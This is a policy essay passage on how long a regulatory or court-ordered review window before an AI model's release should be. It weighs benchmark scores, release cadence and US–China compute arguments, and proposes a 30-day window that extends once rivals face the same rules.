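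A company can launch a model late and still keep its lead. According to figures reported by OODA Loop, Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, solved 80.3% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%, well ahead of GPT-5.5 (58.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (54.2%). Anthropic could have sold Opus 4.8 for another 46 days and still had the best score of those three models, although OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol that month. By September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's pace of releases had fallen behind that of its rivals. A delay does more harm to a company in that position.

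Patel argues that releasing a model to the public already slows a company's research, because it takes a lot of work on things such as filters, user interfaces and arrangements with cloud partners. He expects leading developers to lose interest in public releases if they believe that reaching superintelligence first is worth far more than today's sales. A long wait for public release would give them another reason to keep models internal if the wait for internal use was short.

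Supporters of an industry-wide slowdown in the United States must also answer the objection that Chinese developers would catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US has room to slow down because its main advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a lead of a few months. Parrack notes that this could change if, for example, China pooled its computing power or US export controls failed. Lifland and colleagues add that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal.

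Neither argument helps a single company under an order, because the competitors most likely to take its customers are other American developers, who have plenty of computing power and can launch whenever they like. A court or agency may decide that a company that has caused serious harm should accept this disadvantage, but the order shouldn't make it larger than the review requires. With 14 days already planned, a 30-day window delays the company by about two more weeks, which is less than the usual gap between rivals. A 90-day window delays it by eleven more weeks, enough time for OpenAI to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

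The order could also include terms that take effect if rivals come under similar rules, as Meta's settlement over teenagers' safety does. It could start with a 30-day window and lengthen it to 60 days once the law requires the same of the developer's main competitors.
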